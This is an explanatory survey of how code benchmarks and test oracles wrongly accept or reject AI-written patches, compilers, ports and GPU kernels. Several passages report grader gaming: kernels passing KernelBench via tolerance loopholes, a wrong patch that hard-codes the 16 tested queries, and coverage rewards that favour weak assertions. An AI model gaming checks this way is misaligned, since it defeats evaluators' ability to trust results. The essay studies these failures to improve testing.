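Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests without seeing the failed patches. It was told to loosen only what the task left open and to decline if it disagreed with the judges. The unrepaired program still had to fail each edited suite, while the reference solution and patches that had passed the original tests had to pass it. The model produced acceptable suites for 93 tasks, typically changing about 11 lines, and declined the other 15.

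Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. In one case, a login form had to limit the length of a username in the page's HTML. The original test checked for the integer 255 inside the program. When the test checked the HTML for the limit instead, 22 of 23 regraded patches passed. One of them had stored the text "255", which produces the same page as the integer.

But more patches will pass a weaker test whether or not the original was unfair, so we can't take 61% as the share that were correct. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu used 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, with 417 failed patches. They told the model that these tests were sound but made it loosen one requirement anyway, and 120 of the 417 patches (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of those. The researchers read a few patches from each of the five, and in four of the tasks, the patches they read fixed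 the reported case but missed a related one. Most of the patches that passed in the control were therefore probably wrong, and some of the 1,331 must be wrong in the same way.

When the model was allowed to decline to edit and did not have the judges' findings, it changed none of the 79 control tasks. Under the same instructions, it loosened enough tests on the flagged tasks for 49% of the patches to pass. This difference supports the flags, but less than an independent model's edits would, because the editing model was also one of the two judges and partly repeated its own judgments.

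The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject correct patches more often than other tests do. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 14 to 50 percentage points. Nobody judged the 1,331 patches one by one, so the number of correct ones is uncertain.

The 30 submissions made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,162 passed and 3,838 failed. If all the original passes and all 1,331 regraded passes were correct, the tests rejected 1,331 of 12,493 correct patches, or 11%, and about a third of all the failures were undeserved. This 11% is an approximate ceiling on the false reject rate. The rate would be lower if some of the 1,331 patches were wrong, and higher if some of the original passes were wrong.

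### Strict tests and loose tests

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding a test can only keep or shrink the set that passes. Loosening a test can only keep or enlarge it. So adding tests never makes a suite accept a correct patch it rejected, and loosening them never makes it reject a wrong patch it accepted. Adding a check is safe only if the request requires the behaviour being checked, and dropping one is safe only if the request leaves that behaviour open. Requests often don't make clear which is the case.

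The original test for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was too strict, and its replacement was too loose. According to the issue, pylint should stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test required the cache directory instead, and none of the 30 leading submissions passed. The loosened test in Aggarwal and Hu's study accepted almost any full path containing the name pylint, and all 30 passed. It would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

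Tightening tests can make them reject correct code, even when researchers guard against it. SWE-ABS loosens tests that seem tied to one implementation. It also writes variants of the reference solution that should behave identically, and loosens any test that rejects one. Yu and colleagues still had to correct tests by hand for 53 of the 500 tasks.

Wu and colleagues observe that the reported "false-negative rate" of 10.6% (53 out of 500) is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches rejected. A faulty test might reject anywhere from none to nearly all of the correct patches, depending on how many solvers happen to make the same choice as the developer.

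Running a new test on the reference solution doesn't reveal this fault, because the reference solution passes any test modelled on it. This check does catch cruder mistakes. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Without the check, these tests would reject every correct patch.

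SWE-ABS's stricter tests lowered one agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The score would instead rise to 87.8% if the agent's failed patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were counted as correct. Each study corrected errors in only one direction, so revising the tests does not by itself make either figure a better estimate of the agent's ability.

### Repairing the test or the instruction

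A mismatch between a test and an instruction can be fixed by changing either one. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, began with 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its builders revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests enforced strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task did not specify. They checked the revisions with trial runs by models. The revision covers only reported faults, so unreported ones remain.

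Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks and left strict tests unchanged. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the reference solution added, they required the instruction to state that behaviour without explaining how the solution achieved it. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developer had written the code, because stating the requirement would have revealed the solution. They also discarded tasks with incorrect tests. In one, the interface specified that a function would receive an `Element`, but the test passed it a `Document`.

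One repair concerned a tool that lists the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original instruction, the tool had to use the name of an application's folder when it couldn't read the application's name. Agents followed this instruction and used "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". The revised instruction includes removing the ".app" ending. No agent had solved the task before the revision, but all five agents tried afterwards solved it.

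To check the revised instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the text contains enough information for at least one outsider, though another reader might still interpret it differently.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. These 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up two thirds of the benchmark, but 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading software or the environment, so two thirds is not the share with unfair tests. Unstated requirements and contradictions were the main fault in 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, which is close to the figure derived from OpenAI's audit.

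Faults in the grading software can reject correct work too. The old grader added the hidden tests as edits to the agent's final files. If a correct patch had changed a data file that those edits also changed, the edits could not be applied and the task counted as failed. The old grader wrongly failed 44 runs across two models this way. The new grader restores such files before adding the tests.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, so few correct patches from a strong agent can still be failing. The repairs did much less to stop wrong patches from passing. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added an assertion to another, but their engineers wrote no new tests. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to try to get deliberately wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the 642 tasks, and succeeded on 23. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite any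 search query, but it consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

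## How can code be checked when the right output is unknown?

Most tests in SWE-bench compare a program's behaviour with an expected result that a developer wrote down. Nobody can write the expected result for every program a compiler might translate, or for a matrix of a million numbers. Four methods work without an expected result, so a tester can run them on as many random inputs as time allows.

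### Four checks that need no stored answer

Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs that should do the same job and compares the outputs. For example, a tester could run a new date parser and the one it replaces on a million strings. When the outputs differ, someone still has to find out which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is. Wu and colleagues consider a difference strongest as evidence when the task allows the input and the requirement specifies the correct output. With PatchDiff, a differential test, the issue often didn't specify the correct output.

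Property-based testing generates random inputs and checks a property that must hold for all of them. For a text compressor, decoding the encoded text must return the original, or decode(encode(x)) = x. Suppose the encoder turns "aaab" into "a3b1". Twelve a's in a row then become "a12", and a decoder that reads only one digit per run fails the test. Random letters almost never contain a run of ten or more, so the tester has to make the generator produce long runs. Passing the test also doesn't show that the compressor makes text smaller, because an encoder and decoder that return their input unchanged would pass too.

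Metamorphic testing runs one program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected. For example, adding a filter to a product search should never return products that were missing before, and a tester can check this without knowing which products are correct. A faulty program can still pass, such as a search that always returns no results.

The fourth method uses implicit oracles, such as crashes, hangs and memory errors. Some tools expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden. For instance, AddressSanitizer reports when a program accesses memory it has already released.

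### One pricing program under all four

Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, specifies a small program that prices orders. It adds up the items, takes off a discount (5% once the order reaches $1,000), and charges sales tax on what remains (8% in New York). It rounds the discount and the tax separately to whole cents. Suppose a tester applies these four checks:

- Differential: the results must match those of the shop's old pricing program.
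- Property: subtotal − discount + tax = total, to the cent. This law is part of Di Santi's specification.
- Metamorphic: an order of $950 gets no discount, and an order of $1,000 comes to $950 after its discount, so both must carry the same tax.
- Implicit: the program must not crash or hang.

| Fault in the new program | Differential | Property | Metamorphic | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 9% tax in New York | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
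| Rounds the total only once, at the end | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Taxes the full subtotal, as the old program also does | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Crashes on an empty order | Found if tried | Found if tried | Missed | Found if tried |

The metamorphic check misses the wrong tax rate because the program charges both orders the same wrong tax, $85.50. The rounding fault shows up on an order of $1,000.07. The discount is $50.00 and the tax is $76.01, so the total should be $1,026.08, but a program that rounds only at the end returns $1,026.07.

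In the third row, the new program charges $80 tax on the $1,000 order instead of $76. The old program makes the same mistake, and the law still holds, since 1,000 − 50 + 80 = 1,030. Only the comparison with the $950 order, which correctly pays $76, reveals the fault. A crash would interrupt any check that tried an empty order, but the implicit check works without a second program or a law.

### A compiler checked against GCC

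Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 project in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates source code into machine code. Two correct compilers rarely produce the same machine code, so a tester compares what the translated programs do.

The agents first worked through existing test suites and reached a 99% pass rate on most of them. They then got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one giant task and every agent kept hitting the same bug. Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it broke, the script recompiled some of the new compiler's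 files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for those pairs. The compiler could eventually build Linux for three processor families, although on one it still used GCC for a small part of the start-up code.

A working kernel shows that the compiler can handle the kernel's code. Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote two random program generators for testing compilers, examined how it handled other code. Results already posted on GitHub showed that it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from the other, YARPGen. Csmith doesn't calculate what its programs should print, so testers compile each one with two compilers and compare the results. YARPGen calculates the expected value as it generates the program. One program that exposed a fault only had to divide 3,357,492,005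 by 3 and print the whole-number part.

Regehr gave the failing programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 programs from each generator turned up no further errors. By the usual statistical rule, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of program that the generator writes. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that the generator Csmith had seemingly run out of bugs to find in two leading compilers while other methods were still finding many. Csmith's biases kept it away from parts of the compilers. Regehr has no doubt that the repaired compiler contains more bugs of this kind.

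Compiling valid programs also can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the LLM-generated compiler accepted many programs that the C standard requires a compiler to flag, such as programs that declare the same variable twice in one place. The compiler's source code also contained an optimisation to avoid repeated calculations, but in a few trials it had no effect on the machine code. Comparing outputs can't reveal this, because the compiled program prints the same result whether or not the optimisation works.

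GCC itself is a fallible reference for correct output. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Newer tools have the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports that three days of agent-assisted random testing produced 40 programs that NVIDIA's `ptxas`, which generates machine code for graphics processors, translated wrongly.

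Two compilers can also disagree when neither is at fault, because the C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined. On one such input, Codex tried to repair a compiler that had handled it correctly. Regehr noticed and threw the change away.

### A port checked by the old program's tests

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same suite could test both versions. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and the Rust version passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged it.

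The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust omits the equivalent line from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list in that version, and live reloading broke for some projects, although it worked in the developers' debug build.

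In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original code had 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. A test suite can have more than a million checks and still not include one that loads 300,000 file names.

An existing test suite can also fail code that improves on the old version. One of Bun's tests used a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if parsing it produced an error, because the old parser ran out of memory for nested calls. The Rust parser used less of that memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Comparing outputs with the old version would have had a similar weakness, since the new version fixes 128 bugs and its output would differ wherever one of those bugs had changed the old output.

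Some of the old faults never affected the output. Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time it bundled a certain project, though the bundles were fine. After 2,000 rounds, the old version was using 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. The team looks for such problems with implicit oracles, using tools that track unreleased memory and running every parser on random inputs. This testing has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes.

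### When "equal" means "close enough"

Differential testing needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1, so the order of the steps changes the result. A GPU kernel, a small program that a graphics processor runs on many cores at once, often adds numbers in a different order from the program it replaces. A test that required identical results would therefore reject correct kernels.

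Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is a collection of 250 neural-network operations for which a model has to write faster kernels. Each comes with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The grader runs both and accepts the kernel if every output y is close to the reference value r:

|y − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|.

According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), KernelBench sets both atol and rtol to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. Because atol is an absolute allowance, wrong outputs can pass when the correct values are small.

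Take softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If a row has n equal inputs, each share is 1/n. Here is how the rule treats a kernel that does no work and returns only zeros:

| Input row | Largest correct output | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal numbers | 0.1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1,000 equal numbers | 0.001 | Accepted | Rejected |
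| 393,216 equal numbers | 0.0000025 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 393,216 numbers, one of them larger by 20 | 0.999 | Rejected | Rejected |

One KernelBench problem is to compute softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Two generated kernels passed it at the 16-bit setting without computing softmax, by exploiting the error tolerance. KernelBench's check for cheating missed them because it looks for forbidden library calls, and they made none. At this row length, a tighter tolerance alone would not have caught an output of all zeros, but a single unusually large input in the test would have.

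Some faults appear only with certain input shapes. A kernel that handles 256 numbers at a time and skips any remainder will process a row of 1,024 correctly but leave the last 232 numbers in a row of 1,000 undone. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that KernelBench draws five random inputs, all of the same shape. A checker that also varied the shapes caught all 9 faulty kernels in a small test collection and accepted all 15 correct ones.

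Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, finds that people pick tolerances by hand, copy them from test to test and rarely revisit them. The paper proposes setting them from the errors that correct kernels make in practice. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report that this approach raised the share of faulty kernels caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but also raised the number of correct kernels wrongly rejected from 0 to 20 of 1,882.

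Shah and Shrestha instead calculate how much rounding error to expect. For a sum of N values, they allow an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the relative precision of the number format. For 10,000 values in 32-bit arithmetic, where ε is about 10⁻⁷, the allowed error is about 0.00004 times the scale. Their method works even for an operation nobody has measured. But a tolerance doesn't help with a kernel that gives a different answer on each run, or that returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, the marker for an undefined result.

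### What audits of kernel graders found

Shah and Shrestha ran stricter checks on 2,638 kernels from a public collection whose own pipeline had accepted them. Of these, 62.1% broke at least one requirement, and 39.5% failed in a way that didn't depend on a tolerance. A KernelBench-style test accepted 1,487 of the kernels that the stricter checks rejected, and rejected only 14 of those that the stricter checks accepted.

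Much of the 39.5% comes from one check, which puts NaNs and infinities in the input and requires them to appear in the output wherever the reference has them. Without it, the figure falls to 8.7%, and the wider figure of 62.1% falls to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should handle such values as PyTorch does. That is reasonable if the kernel will be used in training, where a NaN is a sign that something has gone wrong, but it may not matter to someone who only gives the kernel ordinary numbers. The 8.7% is therefore the safer figure for plainly broken kernels, though it leaves out any whose ordinary outputs were merely too inaccurate.

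Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, audited six graders on 716 kernels. To set the tolerance, they ran each reference implementation in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic to measure its rounding error, then allowed a kernel about four times that error. If the relative allowance exceeded one part in a thousand, they gave no verdict on the outputs.

The audit also tested whether a kernel performed the required computation itself. A task may require a new matrix multiplication, but a kernel that calls the library's version instead will still match the reference. So the audit replaced the library's result with random noise. If the kernel's output changed, the kernel depended on the forbidden call.

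Among accepted kernels with an audit verdict, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed, depending on the grader. These failures include forbidden library calls and misleading timings as well as wrong outputs, and some of the kernels were deliberately faulty, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary generated kernels produce wrong outputs. Each grader also wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit (5.2% to 12.2%).

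### When the program and its checker share an error

Comparing two programs works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 1 input in 10,000, and the comparison misses the error only if their wrong answers match. If half of each program's errors come from the same misreading of the request, they agree on a wrong answer for 1 input in 200, which is at least 50 times as often. Adding a third program based on the same misreading doesn't expose those errors.

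The agents that ported Bun copied at least one error from the Zig code, an off-by-one list index. The old and new code gave the same results until the placeholder of 64 lowered the limit on file names and caused the faulty line to run.

Language models make shared errors more likely because one model can easily write the program, the second implementation and the tests. Di Santi calls the extreme case, in which a model approves its own flawed logic, the "Oracle Tautology". Wu and colleagues warn that a new test can rely on the same interpretation of the issue that led to the broken patch. Neither Di Santi nor Wu and colleagues measure how often this happens. The patches described earlier that passed generated tests but failed withheld ones aren't clear evidence of it, because weak tests would produce the same result.

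Di Santi's own experiment shows that agreement between versions of a program can prove little. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten versions of the pricing program and ten of a program that grants or denies access, each in a separate run. All 20 passed more than a thousand cases. For each program, ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. One model wrote all the versions, and the checks came from the same specification, so a shared misreading could have gone unnoticed.

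The specification itself may contain a mistake. It sets the first discount at 100,000 of a currency's smallest units, which is $1,000 for an order in dollars. The specification counts Bahraini dinars in thousandths, so an order in dinars would earn the discount at 100 dinars, or roughly $265. Every program that follows the table will apply the discount at that point, and a checker derived from the same table will accept it, so only someone who knows what the shop wants could tell whether it is a mistake.

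## How can one tell what a test suite would miss?

The audits of SWE-bench exposed weak tests by running them on thousands of agents' patches. Someone with a new test suite has no such collection, and a program that passes every test doesn't show which faults the tests would catch. Testers have long estimated this by measuring how much of the program the tests run, or by planting faults in it and counting how many the tests find.

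### From a fault to a failed test

Suppose a museum charges $20 for visitors aged 18 or over and $12 for younger ones, and anyone with a pass gets in free. The program that computes the price has a small mistake:

```python
def ticket(age, has_pass):
    price = 12
    if age > 18:        # should be age >= 18
        price = 20
    if has_pass:
        price = 0
    return price, "USD"
```

George Mason University's *Model-Driven Test Design*, a set of lecture slides, lists four conditions for a tester to observe a failure. The test must reach the faulty place. The fault must make the program's internal state wrong, which testers call infection. The wrong state must propagate to an output, and the test must check the part of the output that is wrong. A test of `ticket` can fall short at any of these steps:

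| Test | What happens |
|---|---|
| None calls `ticket` | The fault never runs |
| Age 30, no pass, expects $20 | The fault runs, but the comparison is true either way |
| Age 18, with a pass, expects $0 | The price is wrongly $12, then the pass sets it to $0 |
| Age 18, no pass, checks only the currency | The function returns the wrong price, but nothing checks it |
| Age 18, no pass, expects $20 | The test fails and exposes the fault |

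Propagation and checking are separate steps because most of the final state can be wrong while the oracle checks only a part that is right, as *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains. The earlier test that checked only the length of some compressed data was inadequate at the checking step.

### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of items on a given list that the tests have exercised. The first three measures below come from software, but hardware engineers also use them. The other three are specific to hardware or more common there.

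| Measure | Items on the list |
|---|---|
| Line | Every line that can run |
| Branch | Both outcomes of every decision, such as an `if` |
| Condition | Both values of each part of a compound decision |
| Toggle | Each bit of each signal, changing from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 |
| State-machine | The states of a controller, such as idle and sending, and the moves between them |
| Functional | Situations that engineers list from the specification, such as a write arriving when a buffer is full |

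Branch and condition coverage differ for a decision like `if age >= 65 or has_pass`. Testing visitors aged 70 and 30, both without a pass, makes the decision true once and false once, so branch coverage is complete. Condition coverage also requires a visitor under 65 with a pass.

Two tests, age 10 with a pass and age 30 without one, are enough to give `ticket` full line and branch coverage, yet both succeed despite the fault. Coverage shows which code the tests reached, and aiming for it leads testers to try more varied inputs. But it doesn't show whether a fault in that code would have changed the program's state, or whether anything checked the result.

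A testbench can reach full code coverage without checking anything. Suppose the two-bit counter from the first section wrongly outputs 1 when the count is 2 instead of 3. If a testbench resets it twice and lets it run for eight cycles, every line runs, every bit switches from 0 to 1 and back, and the counter visits every state. The wrong value appears at the output, but if the testbench contains no expected values to compare it with, the simulation ends without an error.

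Code coverage also can't reveal a missing feature, because it has no code to measure. Functional coverage can reveal the gap if somebody included that feature in the list of things to test.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing covers all four steps. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails on it and survives if all the tests pass.

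Stryker's *Introduction to mutation testing*, written for users of a mutation tool, starts with a function that returns `user.age >= 18` and gives four mutants of it. Suppose the tests expect false for age 10 and true for age 30:

| Mutant returns | Age 10 | Age 30 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` | False | True | Survives |
| `age < 18` | True | False | Killed |
| Always false | False | False | Killed |
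| Always true | True | True | Killed |

The tests have full branch coverage but kill only three of the four mutants. Only a test at exactly 18 would kill the first. CircleCI (2026) ran Stryker on the same kind of check with a single test. Line coverage was 100%, but two of five mutants survived, including `age > 18`. A mutant can survive because the tests never reach the code or, as Microsoft's *Mutation testing* notes, because the assertions are too weak.

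The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that differ in behaviour from the original. The second number is hard to determine. If the program stores ages as whole years, the mutant `age > 17` gives the same answers as `age >= 18`, so no test can kill it. But if the program accepts 17.5, the mutant gives a different answer for that age and is a real fault.

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent to the original, and the tests kill 81. Dividing by 100 gives a score of 81%, but the tests killed 81 of the 90 mutants that any test could kill, or 90%. No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to read the survivors or accept a score that is too low.

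*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2014 studies that favour mutants over coverage for judging a test suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness. Just and colleagues found that suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, although the available mutation rules leave out some kinds of real fault.

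Language models can write mutants that don't follow fixed rules. SWE-ABS strengthened its tests with subtly wrong patches written this way. Another benchmark, SWE-Mutation, uses agent-written mutants on a larger scale, covering 800 tasks in ten programming languages.

### Mutants made from real hardware repairs

Hardware engineers can qualify a testbench (check that it is fit for use) by planting faults in the RTL and seeing whether the testbench reports them. In a test of this kind, the QiMeng-CodeV-R1 testbench detected 65% of the faults.

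The result depends on which faults the engineers plant. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) derived the faults in *VeriBugBench* from 1,298 bug-fixing commits in 300 Verilog projects by finding recurring repairs and reversing them. For example, some repairs add a missing register assignment inside an `if`, so one of their 19 mutation rules deletes such an assignment from a working design.

Researchers made 7,358 mutants of 45 open-source designs and simulated them with the designs' own testbenches. On average, a testbench ran 73.6% of its design's lines of code but exposed only 36.0% of the design's mutants.

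The 36% could be too high or too low. Meng and colleagues counted a mutant as exposed if its recorded outputs differed from those of the original design. This replaces the testbench's own checks with a comparison against a perfect reference, so the real checks may expose fewer mutants. But the 7,358 mutants include equivalent ones and some that don't compile, which no testbench could expose by this rule.

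GPT-4 then wrote extra stimulus for each project. One memory's original testbench wrote to and read from address zero 100 times, which exposed 22 of 86 mutants. The new stimulus added other addresses, other data patterns, and simultaneous reads and writes, which raised the total to 31. Across all projects, average line coverage rose by 3.2 percentage points and the average share of mutants exposed rose by 3.5.

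Coverage and fault exposure didn't rise in proportion from group to group. In one group of 11 designs, coverage rose by 1.0 point and exposure by 4.6 points. In a group of 23 small designs, coverage rose by 2.2 points and exposure by only 1.8. Running the same lines with better-chosen values can evidently expose more faults than running new lines.

Even mutants based on real repairs leave out some faults. Each VeriBugBench mutant changes the code in one place, while real repairs often change it in several. Changes to declarations, which introduce signals and set their widths, make up 26% of the statement-level edits in the real repairs but only 1.4% of those in the mutants.

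### Trying a suite on correct and wrong patches

Mutation testing measures only how much faulty code a suite accepts. The Django test that required the string "0-0-0" could kill many mutants and still reject correct repairs. Lu and colleagues therefore ran agent-written test suites on both correct and wrong patches.

The researchers began with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model audited the official tests, with human review, and they dropped tasks whose tests looked weak or overspecified. They also dropped tasks whose bug a panel of test-writing agents could consistently reproduce. For the remaining 619 tasks, they collected 82,579 patches from coding agents, an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests.

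An agent's suite had to meet three conditions to succeed on a task:

1. It fails on the unrepaired program and passes on the reference solution.
2. It passes on every correct patch.
3. It fails on every wrong patch.

The best of 12 agent configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 57 of the 619 tasks, or 9.2%. Here are its results and those of three others, in percent:

| Model | Condition 1 met | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Condition 2 met | Condition 3 met | All three met |
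|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 50.2 | 88.6 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 80.2 | 22.9 | 49.4 | 6.0 |

The totals are low mainly because the score is all or nothing, so a suite that judges 132 of 133 patches correctly still fails the task. The conditions also conflict, because a stricter suite rejects more correct patches as well as more wrong ones. Kimi K3's suites rejected every wrong patch on 49% of tasks but met the first condition, telling the faulty program from the reference solution, on only 33%. So on at least 16% of tasks they rejected every wrong patch but did not meet the first condition, most likely because they rejected the reference solution too.

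Some of the disagreements may not come from flaws in the suites. In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when the user gave it several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error when the list of addresses was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty list.

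On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites accepted only 34% of the patches labelled correct. Some of the rejected patches may actually be wrong, but it is unclear how many, because Yao and colleagues' figure for the share of DeepSWE passes that are wrong is very different from Rajan's.

The average rates are more useful than the 9% for deciding whether to rely on such tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by roughly 0.502/0.114, or 4.4. A pass from the example verifier in the first section raises the odds about as much, but that verifier rejected only 10% of correct patches. The tasks were harder than usual because the researchers had removed the easy ones.

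### Rewarding a model for coverage

A program can compute coverage after every run, so coverage is a convenient target for models that write tests. According to Lu and colleagues, Meta's TestGen-LLM keeps a generated test only if it builds, runs reliably and adds coverage. Other researchers use coverage as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

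Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small, to write tests for Python functions. During training, they ran its tests on solutions known to be correct. Tests that crashed earned −2, and tests with a wrong expected value earned between −2 and −1. If the tests passed, the reward depended on their branch coverage c:

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1).

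The constant α sets how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. With α = 3, for example, the reward is 0.73 at 90% coverage and 1 at 100%. The last ten points add 0.27, compared with 0.1 if the reward rose in a straight line, which strengthens the training incentive to reach rare branches. Shi and colleagues also increased the reward for complex code.

On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, training raised branch coverage from 90% to 97% and the share of tests that passed on a correct solution from 40% to 84%. But the reward never required a test to fail on wrong code, so a test that runs every branch and asserts only that the function returned something would earn full marks. The trained model wrote about three assertions per problem, while GPT-4o wrote six. Shi and colleagues suggest that the trained model wrote fewer because each extra assertion might fail.

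Shi and colleagues did test whether the tests could tell good solutions from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote several solutions to each MBPP+ problem, and they picked the one that passed the most tests. The pick was correct 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.7% using the untrained model's tests and 71.3% when picking at random. Training helped, but the improvement may come mostly from more accurate expected values. The ablation study, which removed parts of the reward in turn, measured coverage and pass rates but not how often the pick was correct. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are still poor at distinguishing correct solutions, and suggest adding mutants.

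In *CovR*, Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026) trained models to write hardware stimulus and left output checking to other tools. Code coverage had a weight of 85% in the reward, and the rest depended on format and whether the simulation ran. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average coverage on 203 design tasks rose from 67% to 88%. A testbench that didn't run counted as zero, and the share that ran rose from 78% to 93%. Among those that ran, coverage rose from about 86% to 96%, so more than half of the overall gain came from getting more testbenches to run.

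Abdelatty and colleagues then added the model, working in a loop with feedback from the simulator, to two systems that generate a reference model to check the outputs. They planted ten mutants in each design and counted the testbenches that caught all ten:

| System and tasks | Coverage before and after | Caught all ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, VerilogEval and RTLLM | 20.8% → 43.1% | 6.9% → 9.4% |
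| CorrectBench, CVDP | 1.4% → 25.6% | 1.2% → 0.0% |
| PRO-V-R1, VerilogEval and RTLLM | 67.2% → 79.3% | 28.6% → 32.0% |
| PRO-V-R1, CVDP | 38.2% → 55.4% | 1.2% → 1.2% |

On average, coverage rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of testbenches that caught every mutant rose by only 1.2 points. The second figure may hide some progress, since it excludes a testbench that went from catching five mutants to catching nine but still missed others.

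The extra stimulus also reduced the share of testbenches that passed the original, fault-free design by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute this drop to errors in the generated reference models that the narrower stimulus had not exposed. These errors make the checker reject correct designs.

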